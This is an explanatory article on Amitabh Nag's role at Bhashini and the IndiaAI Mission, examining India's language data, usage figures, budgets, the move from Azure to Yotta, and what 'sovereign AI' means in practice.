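# Amitabh Nag on sovereign Indian foundation models and the IndiaAI Mission

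## Who is Amitabh Nag, and what are Bhashini and the IndiaAI Mission?

Amitabh Nag is an Indian technology executive who has run Bhashini since March 2023. Bhashini is the Indian government's platform for speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis in Indian languages. In March 2024, the government approved the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme that subsidises computing, datasets and Indian foundation models. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. The most familiar kind is the large language model (LLM), which learns mainly from text and interprets and generates language.

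Nag often talks at conferences and to the press about how much of its AI India should own. This is usually called sovereign AI, meaning AI whose data, models or computing a country controls, though people who use the phrase disagree about which of those must be domestic. He is in charge of some of the programmes involved but not others, which is easy to miss because they share a ministry and, in part, a director.

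### Nag's career and posts

Nag came to Bhashini after a long career in the IT industry. In October 2024 he joined the board of NCGTC, a state-owned credit-guarantee company. The biography on its site, *Shri Amitabh Nag*, lists roles at Coforge, HP and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), and gives his specialities as business management, sales and marketing, and running IT projects. It mentions no research in machine learning. Inc42's *Bhashini CEO Amitabh Nag Gets Additional Charge As Director Of IndiaAI* adds earlier work with the electronics and IT ministry and the agriculture ministry.

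Before the IndiaAI Mission began, the ministry set up seven working groups to plan its parts, and IndiaAI published their reports in October 2023. Nag chaired Working Group 2, which designed an "India Dataset Platform" and had 15 members from universities, civil society and companies such as Intel and Oracle. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amitabh Nag* wrongly says the group is building India's first large-scale datasets for AI research. The group proposed a federated system in which each ministry would keep its own data, a shared catalogue would show what existed, and a user's query would go to whichever system held the answer.

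The platform opened in March 2025 as AIKosh, the IndiaAI Mission's public repository of datasets and models. That month Nag announced that he had taken "additional charge" of it and of the Mission's initiative for developing applications. Inc42 does not report that he runs IndiaAI as a whole, despite the headline. Cypher's *Amitabh Nag*, a speaker biography for a 2026 conference, still lists both posts.

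AIKosh started with 300 datasets and 80 models. By December 2025 it held over 5,500 datasets and 251 models, according to *Transforming India with AI* (2025), a briefing from the government's Press Information Bureau. The briefing also lists 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads, or fewer than five downloads per item.

### How Bhashini began

The idea came from the prime minister's council of science advisers. The original aim, according to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *Natural Language Translation*, was to combine machine and human translation so that people without strong English could study science in their mother tongue.

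Swarajya's *How India Is Using AI To Build The Internet For Local Languages* describes what happened next. Finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman announced a translation mission in February 2021. The electronics and IT ministry approved it in October, and it received Rs 495.51 crore (just under Rs 5 billion) for three years. Work started in February 2022, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi launched the mission on 4 July 2022.

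Official documents confirm that Bhashini launched in July 2022. The Press Information Bureau's *BHASHINI* (2022) places the launch at the opening of that year's Digital India Week in Gandhinagar. *Status of Bhashini* (2023), a minister's written answer to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, also gives July 2022 and describes a three-year mission covering all 22 "scheduled" languages, the ones listed in India's constitution. Bhashini had been announced in 2021, and Nag took over in 2023. Nothing in the official record supports a 2024 launch. The mission's three-year term ended in 2025, but the platform has continued since.

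Bhashini's predecessor, a government programme called Technology Development for Indian Languages, had already produced translation systems, speech tools and shared datasets, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence for Culture and Languages* (2026).

### How a spoken translation works

Suppose a Tamil speaker asks a Hindi-speaking clerk about a pension. Bhashini can handle the question in three steps:

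1. A speech recognition model turns the Tamil audio into Tamil text.
2. A machine translation model turns the Tamil text into Hindi text.
3. A speech synthesis model reads the Hindi text aloud.

The clerk's answer then goes through three more steps in the other direction. Each model works only from the previous model's output, so if the first model transcribes a name incorrectly, the name will probably still be wrong in the spoken Hindi.

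Smaller tools support the main three. Tech Observer describes a denoiser that removes background noise from recordings, and a normaliser that converts between written and spoken forms, so that "₹500" becomes "five hundred rupees". Other tools identify which language someone is speaking or who is speaking when. In Republic's *BHASHINI CEO Amitabh Nag Outlines Vision for AI-Driven Language Inclusion* (2025), Nag names two jobs besides the main three: reading printed and handwritten documents, and creating digital dictionaries.

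People can use these services through a mobile app or a plug-in that translates websites, and developers can call the models from their own software. In December 2023, Modi used Bhashini to translate a Hindi speech into Tamil for an audience in Varanasi. At the 2025 Maha Kumbh festival, a chatbot built on Bhashini gave pilgrims directions and event information in 11 languages.

Official and press accounts agree that Bhashini handles text in 36 languages, but they differ on how many it supports by voice. Republic's report of Nag's talk gave 24 in July 2025, the Press Information Bureau gave 22 in February 2026, and the state broadcaster gave 23 a month later, in News On AIR's *BHASHa INterface for India- BHASHINI enables availability of advanced AI models* (2026). By any of these counts, several languages that Bhashini can translate in text still have no voice service. The 2011 census counted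 99 non-scheduled languages in addition to the 22 scheduled ones, so Bhashini supports neither text nor voice in many of the country's languages.

Nag's division runs the platform, but much of the model-building happens elsewhere. Republic reports that over 70 educational institutions worked with Bhashini on models for the 22 scheduled languages. One centre of this work is AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. In *Bhashini’s Amitabh Nag on Breaking Language Barriers in India*, an early 2024 interview with Analytics India Magazine, Nag said that the institute, working with AI4Bharat, had a pipeline for collecting and labelling data and training models on it. The magazine also credits Bhashini with the 2023 release of IndicTrans2, an open-source model that translates across all 22 languages. The platform now offers more than 350 models, including, since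 March 2026, some from Sarvam AI, a company that the IndiaAI Mission supports.

### What the usage figures mean

In that early 2024 interview, Nag said the platform's developer services received about 100,000 hits a day. Since then, he and other officials have mostly counted inferences, which are single runs of a trained model on an input, such as translating one sentence. *Digital India BHASHINI Division enables availability of advanced AI models* gives the fullest count from March 2026. The latest count is in webindia123's *Data is the oil for AI models*, a news-agency report of a panel where Nag spoke.

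| Date | Total inferences | Per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | not given | about 100,000 hits | Analytics India Magazine |
| July 2025 | over 3 billion | not given | Republic |
| 9 February 2026 | over 4 billion | not given | Press Information Bureau |
| March 2026 | over 6 billion | over 15 million | *Digital India BHASHINI Division enables availability of advanced AI models* |
| 3 December 2026 | over 9 billion | over 24 million | webindia123 |

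The 2024 figure can't be compared directly with the others, because hits and inferences are different units. A hit is a request from a piece of software, and one request can run several models. Counting inferences doesn't show how many people used the service or how many conversations they had. The pension question takes at least three inferences, and at least six once the clerk has answered. A website that translates its pages sentence by sentence uses forty inferences on a page of forty sentences, perhaps for a single reader who only glances at it.

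Nag said the July 2025 total of 3 billion inferences meant that "three billion times, language was not a barrier." That would be true only if each inference was a separate, successful translation for someone who needed it. If all the traffic had been speech, 3 billion inferences would amount to at most 1 billion one-way translations, or 500 million exchanges of a question and an answer. If most of it was text, the number of translated passages would be closer to 3 billion, but Nag did not give the split. Either way, the total includes bad translations and translations for readers who already knew the original language. It is decent evidence of the load on the servers, but much weaker evidence of how many people got past a language barrier.

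The totals do not match the daily rates well either. Growing from 4 billion inferences on 9 February to 6 billion by 12 March would have taken about 65 million a day, more than four times the rate officials reported in March. The February total was probably already out of date when the press office published it. After March, the total grew more slowly than the daily rates imply. At a steady 15 million a day, Bhashini would have reached 10 billion by early December, and by then the reported rate had risen to 24 million, yet the reported total was "more than nine billion". Perhaps the daily figures describe busy days, or officials update the total less often. The figures seem reliable enough to show billions of inferences and strong growth since 2024, but not to measure the growth between any two rows of the table.

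In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau reported 1.2 million downloads and over 450 active customers. That month's 4 billion inferences amount to more than 3,000 per download, so most of the traffic probably comes through other organisations' software, including the 500 or more government websites that use the platform.

### The IndiaAI Mission

The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore, roughly 1.25 billion US dollars at the time. That is about twenty times what Bhashini received for its first three years. PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem* lists seven components, which officials now call pillars. The budget lines below come from a December 2024 answer in the Rajya Sabha (2024). The compute line is the total minus the other pillars and Rs 102.69 crore of overheads.

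| Pillar | What it is for | Rs crore |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Subsidised processors for start-ups and researchers | 4,563.36 |
| Innovation Centre | Indian foundation models | 1,971.37 |
| Startup Financing | Funding for AI companies | 1,942.50 |
| FutureSkills | Courses, fellowships and training labs | 882.94 |
| Application Development | AI tools for problems that ministries and states put forward | 689.05 |
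| Datasets Platform | AIKosh | 199.55 |
| Safe & Trusted AI | Tools and guidelines for responsible use | 20.46 |

Compute gets 44 per cent of the IndiaAI Mission's budget, and the datasets platform gets under 2 per cent. Bhashini's first budget was about two and a half times as large as the datasets platform's.

The compute money pays for access to GPUs, the processors that most AI models are trained and run on. The cabinet's target was 10,000. By December 2025 the Mission offered more than 38,000 at Rs 65 an hour, according to the Press Information Bureau. Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*, on a government site last updated in October 2026, still gives that total. Companies supply the GPUs as a cloud service, and users book them through a government portal.

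The number of GPUs on offer does not show how much they are used. An August 2026 report from the news agency ANI, *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), says that the government had approved 237 projects for subsidised computing and sanctioned 9.3 million GPU hours. All 38,000 GPUs running continuously would use up those hours in about ten days. The comparison would be unfair if officials count the model builders' allocations separately, and the report does not make clear whether they do.

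IndiaAI received over 500 proposals for foundation models and had picked twelve teams by the end of 2025, including Sarvam AI and BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay. By August 2026 it was supporting 20 proposals. Twelve are for large multimodal models, which work with images or sound as well as text, and eight are for small language models.

### How the two programmes relate

Bhashini and the IndiaAI Mission both sit inside Digital India Corporation, a not-for-profit company that the electronics and IT ministry set up, but Bhashini is not part of the Mission. The company's *Organization Profile* lists the Digital India Bhashini Division and IndiaAI among its seven "independent business divisions". The Bhashini division dates from 2022 and the IndiaAI division from 2023, according to the company's *DIC Journey*. On paper, they have separate budgets and neither reports to the other.

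Nag is the main personal link between Bhashini and the IndiaAI Mission. He runs Bhashini and directs two of the Mission's seven pillars, datasets and applications, which together account for less than 9 per cent of its budget. None of his listed posts covers the compute pillar or the choice of which foundation models to fund. He is therefore describing his own work when he talks about language data, but mostly other officials' programmes when he discusses a national LLM or the supply of GPUs.

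## Why does Nag say India needs its own language data and models?

Nag's case is mostly about data. Since 2023 he has argued that most digital systems assume their users know English, and that many Indian languages have too little digital text or recorded speech for developers to change this, so someone has to collect more. He also thinks the result should be public infrastructure, because everyone has to be able to use it. He made these points in separate interviews and talks, and some have much better evidence than others.

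### Systems built for English

In July 2023 Nag told Swarajya that Bhashini was providing tools "through which the machine can understand voice". Voice matters to him because a spoken service also works for people who can't read. He makes the same point in an undated Swissnex interview, *Language AI Helps Include People Across Digital, Language and Literacy Divides*, where he says that "most digital systems were otherwise in English".

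In early 2024 he extended the complaint to AI models, telling Analytics India Magazine that "a majority of the foundational models are monolingual". That was a fair description of the open models that Indian developers were adapting at the time. Khan and Khapra (2024), in *Indic LLM Suite*, a post from AI4Bharat, describe Indian projects that mostly started from English-only models, typically Meta's Llama 2. It was less accurate for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Khan and Khapra say performed well in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Urdu.

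The claim has also become harder to defend. By February 2026 Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.6 with improvements in ten Indian languages, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *In India, Language Is AI’s Next Infrastructure Challenge*. The article quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that language models are multilingual but "better in the languages they're trained on most". Nag's complaint would still hold if it were about uneven quality across languages.

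### Languages with almost no data

In December 2024 Nag said that only six or seven Indian languages had significant digital data, according to Business Today's *Bhashini CEO Amitabh Nag highlights AI platform’s role in bridging language gaps*. Khan and Khapra's figures allow a rough check. Their team built a training corpus called Sangraha from websites, scanned documents, transcripts and machine translations, and counted its tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. These are some of the totals from March 2024:

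| Language | Tokens | Share from machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 34.5 billion | 28% |
| Bengali | 30.0 billion | 46% |
| Odia | 12.5 billion | 90% |
| Assamese | 12.0 billion | 97% |
| Sindhi | 258 million | none |
| Konkani | 10.1 million | none |
| Bodo | 1.5 million | none |
| Santali | 0.3 million | none |
| Dogri | 0.06 million | none |

Seven of the 22 scheduled languages, including the last four in the table, had about 34 million tokens between them. Hindi alone had a thousand times as much. Nag's "six or seven" matches the six languages with over 3 billion tokens from sources the team had verified. That match depends on the cutoff, since thirteen languages had over 1 billion. Sindhi, which Nag has named alongside Bodo as a low-resource language, had about 170 times as much text as Bodo.

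AI4Bharat works with Bhashini, so its figures are not fully independent of Nag's claim, and the corpus includes only what its researchers had gathered by early 2024. Still, their choice of sources is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Nag is right that developers have to create data before they can build a good model for Bodo, Santali or Dogri, though the shortage is mild by comparison for Hindi.

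### Why public infrastructure, and what it would contain

Nag told Swissnex that language AI "has to be public infrastructure: by definition it must be used by everyone". That doesn't quite follow, because nearly everyone uses a mobile phone and private companies run many of the networks. Nag also has to assume that companies won't serve small languages well on their own. This is plausible for Dogri, where a company would have to pay for data before it had anything to sell, but less so for Hindi, which has about 600 million speakers.

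The model he has in mind is digital public infrastructure: shared systems, such as India's identity and payment systems, on which public bodies and companies build services. For language, he describes five layers:

1. **Data:** a dataset for each language, which Nag calls the "lowest and most important layer".
2. **Models:** the speech and translation models that developers train on those datasets.
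3. **Platform:** the service through which other software calls the models.
4. **Applications:** the products that start-ups, companies and government bodies build.
5. **Ecosystem, or adaptation:** the ways in which different groups fit the system to their own needs and dialects.

Adding a language requires a new dataset and a new model, while the upper layers stay largely the same. By Nag's count, the 22 official languages need 22 datasets and 22 models. In practice, however, a single translation model, IndicTrans2, handles all 22 languages. Still, the design does not require a general-purpose LLM.

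### How Bhashini collects data

Nag often calls the early data collection "brute force". Fieldworkers used a mobile app to show people pictures of things like monuments or food, and recorded what they said about them. Others then transcribed and translated the recordings. Pictures suit this work because speakers don't need to read a prompt, and they probably sound more natural describing a meal in their own words than reading a sentence aloud. Nag told Business Today that over 200 people took part.

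Translation models need parallel text, meaning the same sentences in two languages. For Bodo, Bhashini found speakers who also knew English and had them translate Bodo content into English. In early 2024 Nag said about 200 translators were collecting data in the field. Bhashini also worked with Karya, a data cooperative that has built datasets for Microsoft and Google. According to Shaastra, an IIT Madras magazine, Karya and similar companies recruit freelance speakers through charities, self-help groups and district officers.

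Bhasha Daan ("language donation") asks the public to do some of this for free by contributing speech or text to what the government described in 2022 as an open repository. In early 2024 Nag told Analytics India Magazine that it was "performing well, but not meeting our initial expectations". By December 2026 he was more positive, saying voluntary campaigns had met with a fair degree of success, according to IANS's *Data key to take language AI to every citizen* (2026). He gave no contribution figures either time, so it is hard to tell whether the campaign improved or his expectations fell.

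State governments now run paid and unpaid campaigns with Bhashini. Goa's chief minister launched the state's campaign, which collects Konkani. Konkani seems a sensible target because it had only 10 million tokens in Sangraha and Goa's government has more reason than most to care about it. In January 2026, Nag described another initiative, Samudaye, as an "ecosystem" in which data creators, translators, users and governments build language technology together (Press Information Bureau, 2026).

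Unwritten languages are harder because Bhashini translates from text, so developers first have to settle on a way to write them down. At a February 2026 event, Nag said that Bhashini had recently digitised a tribal language with no script. The rough transcript in Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* (2026) spells it "Bheeli", which is presumably Bhili, spoken in western and central India. A separate government translator, Adi Vaani, also covers Bhili. According to Drishti IAS's *Aadi Vaani*, it builds on IndicTrans2 and on Meta's No Language Left Behind model. Indian developers have therefore found a foreign model useful as a starting point even for tribal languages.

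### Why he deploys models that still make mistakes

Nag thinks a team that waits for a perfect system will never serve 1.4 billion people. "The world of AI improves only by usage," he said in October 2024 (quoted in Gupta, 2024, *‘AI For All’ Capability Builder*). His method is to pick a narrow task, release something usable, collect data from that task and retrain the model. People who find the service useful then have a reason to contribute more data. In December 2026 he gave telephone services and job searches in local languages as examples.

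A voice payment app is one example of this. In 2023 Nag gave the sample command "Dus rupay pay karo" ("pay ten rupees"), a Hindi sentence with an English verb in the middle. In a 2024 interview with The Interview World, he said that a general model did poorly in the app's first trials. He said accuracy reached 95 to 100 per cent after his team collected data for payments and retrained the model. He didn't give the starting figure or say how the team measured accuracy, but a large gain is believable because people making payments use a limited set of words.

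The approach has two weaknesses. Early users suffer from the errors, and a wrong payment harms them more than a clumsy translation of a tourist website. It also works best for languages that already have a passable model. A Dogri speaker who gets nonsense from a service has little reason to return, so the languages with the least data may improve the slowest. Those languages still need field collection and state campaigns, however many people use Bhashini in Hindi.

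### Knowing a language and knowing a culture

In an undated interview with India Business & Trade, Nag said the aim was to "keep AI close to our type of society, work, and diversity". His examples cover quite different kinds of knowledge.

Some of Nag's reasons are about language. At the February 2026 event, he recalled starting school as a Bengali speaker who also had to use Hindi and English. Bengali uses the same verb for eating and drinking, so a child who translates word for word will talk about eating water. Nag remembered classmates laughing at that sort of mistake. A translation model can make the same mistake, and enough good parallel text should fix it.

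Names need more specific language data. Nag said that the Survey of India, the national mapping agency, had about 1.6 million place names still to digitise. Bhashini signed an agreement with the agency on 20 January 2026. Construction World's *BHASHINI, Survey of India Sign MoU for Toponym Data Digitisation* describes how surveyors record local pronunciations in the field and Bhashini's speech recognition turns the recordings into text for a database that staff can validate. Bhashini also builds glossaries, which tell a system how to handle particular terms. Digital Watch's *ElevenLabs Voice AI Session & NCRB/NPMFireside Chat* gives the example of "Vakil Saab Bridge", from a session on Bhashini's website plug-in. *Vakil saab* is a respectful term for a lawyer, so a system that doesn't recognise the name might translate it literally.

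A model can learn a language's grammar without learning its speakers' culture. In December 2026 Nag spoke of stories told by the Lepcha, a people of the eastern Himalayas, which are "being lost because they are expressed only verbally". His colleague Abhishek Singh gave another example at the February event, from a film about tribal women in Jharkhand who label images for an American company. One woman refuses to label a worm as a pest because she knows from her local forest that it eats only dying leaves. She could have explained this in any language, but the company's labels gave her no way to record it.

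Asking a model the same question in English and in an Indian language can separate the two problems. Khan and Khapra did this with Yercaud, a hill town in Tamil Nadu. GPT-3.5 identified it correctly in English but gave wildly wrong answers in Hindi and Telugu, so the model had the fact but couldn't retrieve it in those languages. They also show ChatGPT struggling with a question about Indian culture in English, so language can't be the explanation there. The method is sound, though these are single examples from old models.

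Indian data does not automatically solve the cultural problem either. Machine-translated text makes up 97 per cent of the Assamese portion of Sangraha, and it comes from English Wikimedia, the family of sites that includes Wikipedia. A model trained on it would learn Assamese mostly from articles that people wrote in English, so it might become fluent and still know little about Assam. Collecting what Assamese speakers say and write would teach a model more about their culture, which is a good argument for Nag's slower methods.

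Adding translation to an LLM has the same limit. In February 2026 Bhashini and Current AI, a public-private partnership, showed a handheld device that answers spoken questions about a photograph. It translates the question into English, passes it to an LLM and translates the answer back. The user can speak Hindi throughout, but the answer still depends on the LLM's training.

### Do foreign models still do worse?

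Khan and Khapra reported in March 2024 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 performed well in Hindi but struggled with Odia, Kashmiri and Dogri. They also found that the models needed up to four times as many tokens for the same content in Indian languages, which makes answers slower and more expensive. These findings supported Nag's premise at the time, especially for smaller languages. But both models are long out of date, and the findings may not hold for their successors.

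More recent claims favour Indian models without settling the question:

- **Sarvam AI:** In a 2026 talk, co-founder Vivek Raghavan said that the company's 105-billion-parameter model beat GPT-OSS and Gemini Flash on benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty*. GPT-OSS is OpenAI's open model and Flash is Google's faster, cheaper line, so neither represents the best that its maker can do.
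- **BharatGen:** Its speech recognition brought a 30 per cent relative improvement in word error rate on Parliament's television channel, according to Open's *Voice of India*. Word error rate compares the number of wrong, missing and extra words with the length of the correct transcript. A 30 per cent improvement could mean going from 50 errors per hundred words to 35, or from 10 to 7. Without the starting rate and the name of the earlier system, the figure can't rank BharatGen against foreign competitors.
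- **Bhashini:** In 2025 Nag told Nijhum Rudra of Elets News Network that its translations were "well above current market standards", but gave no figures.

The Wadhwani Foundation's *India's pragmatic path to large language models (LLMs)* reports that Indian-language data made up 25 per cent of the training data for BharatGen's Param 1, a small bilingual LLM, compared with 0.01 per cent for Meta's Llama. The difference in priorities is striking, but these are shares of datasets of different sizes, and they don't measure how well either model answers questions.

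None of these claims distinguishes Hindi from Bodo or Santali, or fluency from cultural knowledge. A model could have the best average across Indian languages because it is excellent in Hindi and Tamil, and still be useless in Dogri. A fair comparison would include the strongest foreign models, use questions written by native speakers, and give a score for each language. It would also test speech separately and repeat the cultural questions in English. Until someone runs that comparison, the case for Indian data in low-resource languages rests on the shortage of such data, which is well documented. The claim that Indian models now outperform the best foreign ones has much weaker support, particularly for Hindi.

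### Does Nag want an Indian LLM?

Nag does not directly call for India to build its own general-purpose LLM in any of these interviews and talks, which date from July 2023 to December 2026. When he talks about building models, he usually means speech and translation. In 2024 he told The Interview World that Bhashini specialises in translation models, which he distinguished from generative AI. Early that year he offered to help others, inviting "anyone and everyone building LLMs to serve the Indian market" to get in touch. Bhashini was already helping three Indian LLM projects with training data.

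He also treats LLMs as one tool among several. In October 2024 he compared two ways to give a system the vocabulary for a particular job. One is to use an LLM with a billion parameters and hope that it was trained on the right words, and the other is to build a glossary step by step. "We need to work on both," he said (Gupta, 2024, *LLMs, Enterprise Adoption and Accountability to Fuel India’s AI Ambition*). Two months later, when Business Today asked whether India needed small, medium or large models, he answered that it depends on the use case.

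Others have argued more strongly than Nag that India needs its own language data and models. In 2023 Hema Murthy of IIT Madras told Swarajya that Bhashini should build indigenous technology, including LLMs, and "not piggyback on ChatGPT or other OpenAI models". In 2025 Abhishek Singh called for a voice-enabled Indian LLM, according to Convergence India's *India must build a voice enabled LLM tailored to our needs*. S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, argued that Indian datasets would help remove "foreign bias", as reported in Outlook Business' *India AI Dataset Platform AI Kosh will Help Remove Foreign Bias*. Nag came closest in July 2025, when he described Bhashini as "built for us, by us", but he was talking about a translation platform.

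Nag was clearest about who should build models on 3 December 2026, when he said, "If we can help with the data, others can build the models," and added that this was the government's focus, according to webindia123. This is consistent with his five layers, in which data is the bottom and most important layer. It fits the IndiaAI Mission less well, since the Mission budgeted about ten times as much for foundation models as for its datasets platform.

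Nag did not limit "others" to Indian developers. If Bhashini publishes good Bodo recordings under an open licence, Google and OpenAI could train on them, and so could Sarvam AI. That might be the quickest way to get Bodo speakers a useful service, but India would control only how the data is collected, not the models that most people use.

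## What does Nag say about computing power and dependence on foreign companies?

Nag has said less about computing than about data. Most of his comments date from February 2026, when Bhashini announced that it had moved from a foreign cloud company to an Indian one. He welcomed the move for the control it gives Bhashini. He also gave figures for the platform's workload, which suggest that translation needs surprisingly few GPUs. Those GPUs are still American, so Bhashini continues to depend on foreign companies for hardware.

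### The move from Microsoft to Yotta

Bhashini used to run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's undated customer page *Overcoming the language barrier* lists the Azure products used for the platform's 300 or more models: rented GPU machines, managed databases, and Azure ML, a set of tools for training and running models. The page quotes Nag on the importance of language in AI, but not on the choice of cloud.

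On 9 February 2026 the Indian company Yotta Data Services, which has data centres near Mumbai and Delhi, announced that it now hosted Bhashini. In its press release, Yotta (2026) called the previous host only a "global hyperscaler", the industry's term for a very large cloud company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google. The web page for Yotta's *Sovereign AI Cloud Transformation Report* describes a migration "from Microsoft Azure", which, together with Microsoft's own page, confirms that the previous host was Microsoft.

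The date of the move is less clear. Yotta said the work took two to three months, but it also said its Shakti Cloud had powered Bhashini's services at the Maha Kumbh festival in early 2025, so it must have been handling some of Bhashini's traffic a year before the announcement. Perhaps the festival was a trial and the rest of the platform moved later.

Yotta moved more than 200 tebibytes in over 3.5 billion files, and said it lost none of the data. A tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes, so the average file was about 63 kilobytes, roughly the size of two seconds of uncompressed speech at the quality speech recognition models commonly use. Yotta also moved the models, the databases and the interfaces that other software uses to call Bhashini.

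Some of the software also had to change, because Azure ML and Azure's managed databases are Microsoft products. Yotta's chief executive, Sunil Gupta, said the project was not merely a "lift and shift", according to Daily Excelsior's *Bhashini migrates to Yotta’s sovereign AI cloud*. His engineers built clusters of Nvidia H100 GPUs, tuned the speech and language models' pipelines, and switched to open-source software in containers. A container packages a program with the software it needs, so it can run on different companies' machines. If the containers work as intended, Bhashini could leave Yotta more easily than it left Microsoft.

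### Did the move improve the service?

Yotta claims up to 40 per cent better performance, 20 to 30 per cent lower costs and 99.99 per cent uptime. These figures come from the supplier and its client, who both have reason to present the move as a success. Neither the press release nor the web page for the transformation report gives a baseline. "Performance" could mean either faster replies or more inferences per GPU.

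The savings and the speed may be the same gain counted twice. If each GPU handles 40 per cent more inferences for the same hourly price, the cost per inference falls by 29 per cent, which is almost exactly the top of Yotta's range. Yotta also doesn't say over what period it measured its 99.99 per cent uptime. That figure allows about 53 minutes of downtime in a year, or 13 minutes in three months.

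A proper baseline would also have to separate the effect of Indian hosting from that of everything else that changed. Bhashini got new GPUs and re-engineered software when it switched hosts, and it might have become just as fast by making those changes on Azure.

Nag's own reasons were "greater control, resilience, and scalability". Control is the most convincing. Microsoft has data centres in India, so Bhashini's data may never have left the country, but American law can require an American company to hand over data it stores abroad. An Indian host is less exposed to such demands. The containers do more for resilience than Yotta's nationality does, because Bhashini still depends on its host staying online. Scalability is the weakest reason, since Microsoft has far more machines than Yotta. It is plausible mainly if lower prices let Bhashini afford more capacity.

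Nag also called the move a blueprint "as we transition to a fully sovereign stack". A stack is the technologies that a service depends on, from the chips to the app. His wording implies that the transition is unfinished. Gupta, by contrast, said Bhashini was already "running fully on a sovereign AI cloud stack". The IT ministry said Bhashini operated entirely on Indian cloud and GPU infrastructure, according to News On AIR's *Yotta Data Services deploys BHASHINI’s end-to-end sovereign AI cloud on Government platforms* (2026).

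### How much computing does Bhashini need?

At the February 2026 event with Current AI, Nag said that Bhashini was running about 15 million inferences a day "with a 200 GPU system", according to the transcript from Digital Watch. The average load on each GPU is easy to work out:

- 15,000,000 inferences ÷ 200 GPUs = 75,000 per GPU per day
- 75,000 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day = about 0.9 per GPU per second

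Traffic is probably heavier in the daytime. If all of it arrived within eight hours, each GPU would handle 2.6 inferences a second. By December 2026 the reported daily total had risen to 24 million inferences, which would average 1.4 a second per GPU over a full day if Bhashini still had 200 GPUs.

There is some doubt about whether the 15 million counts requests or inferences. Daily Excelsior reports it as "translation requests", and a spoken request can take three inferences. The calculation uses inferences because Nag used that word at the later event. The newspaper also reports that he put the running total at about 5 billion on 9 February, the same day the Press Information Bureau gave it as over 4 billion. This supports the suspicion that the bureau's figure was out of date.

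Bhashini's 200 GPUs are equal to about 0.5% of the 38,000 that the IndiaAI Mission offers. They are also about a twentieth of the number Sarvam AI used to train its models, which was at least 4,096 H100s according to Nvidia's *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People*. Sarvam's GPUs were also at Yotta.

A common rule of thumb is that running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, while training one takes about six. (Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns.) A translation model with 1 billion parameters would need about 120 billion operations to translate a sentence that comes to 60 tokens, counting both languages.

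Training an LLM that uses 10 billion parameters for each token on 1 trillion tokens would take 500 billion times as much arithmetic as translating that one sentence. At 15 million sentences a day, Bhashini would need about 90 years to do that much arithmetic. These are round numbers, not measurements of either system, and GPUs often work less efficiently on short requests, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

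The gap comes partly from the size of the models and partly from the difference between running and training them. Bhashini now also offers some of Sarvam's models. If millions of people asked a 105-billion-parameter model long questions every day, 200 GPUs might no longer be enough.

Demand for the Mission's GPUs is similarly split. In *India's AI compute race*, Akshita Singh (2026) quotes cloud consultant Abhijeet Kate as saying that training uses around 80 per cent of GPU hours, although more than 60 per cent of the start-ups requesting access want GPUs for inference. A few model builders therefore take most of the capacity, while most applicants want to run trained models, as Bhashini does.

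In the same article, Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, says that many of the available GPUs are better suited to inference than to training the most advanced models. This makes the Mission's 38,000 GPUs less impressive for training, but it matters less for a service like Bhashini. Subbarao also warns that "50,000 H100s will not save you if you have a thin training corpus". Nag similarly considers data the most important layer, though he has not used this view to criticize the Mission's spending.

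Bhashini is also trying to do without a data centre. The handheld device it built with Current AI runs all its models offline on a small Nvidia computer. To make the models fit, Bhashini's engineers quantised them, which means storing their parameters with less numerical precision. This usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Shalindra Pal Singh, a general manager at Bhashini, said they had avoided any loss, but gave no test results. Nag likes the device because people could use it anywhere, even without an internet connection.

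### How sovereign is the new system?

The move replaced some foreign suppliers but not others:

| Layer | On Azure | On Yotta |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud operator | Microsoft | Yotta |
| GPUs | Rented GPU machines, maker not given | Nvidia H100s |
| Software for running models | Azure ML | Open-source containers and Nvidia Cloud Functions |
| Databases | Azure managed databases | Databases on Yotta's cloud |

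Nvidia is an American company, so Bhashini's "Indian GPU infrastructure" means American-designed chips that an Indian company operates. Bhashini also depends on Nvidia's software. In March 2026 the Bhashini division credited Nvidia Cloud Functions, a service for deploying models and assigning GPUs to them, with a role in Bhashini's first 6 billion inferences. In the same official statement, the division described Bhashini's cloud as vendor-agnostic and independent of foreign hyperscalers. The claim of independence from hyperscalers is fair, because Nvidia supplied the technology without hosting the platform. The "vendor-agnostic" claim is harder to accept for a system that uses one vendor's chips and deployment service. Bhashini could probably replace the service, but that would take engineering work.

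Yotta has other American partners too. It is working with AWS on a cloud for the National Informatics Centre, the government's IT agency, according to Amazon's *AWS and Yotta Data Services collaborate to deploy hybrid cloud infrastructure*. Nothing suggests that Bhashini runs on it, but the project shows how loosely people use the word "sovereign" in this market. India's wider plans show this too. ThePrint reports that the country has announced more than $200 billion in commitments to AI infrastructure, and that foreign cloud providers will build and operate most of that capacity.

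In August 2025 Abhishek Singh, who heads the IndiaAI Mission, cited Bhashini as the sort of project that makes "sovereignty tangible", according to Business Today's *The sovereign AI race* (2025). When the moderator at the February 2026 event asked him to define sovereignty, Singh said that full sovereignty would mean controlling five layers: energy, data centres, chips, models and applications. He did not think any country controlled them all. He said India lacked the chips, but might design its own in three to five years and manufacture them in five to ten.

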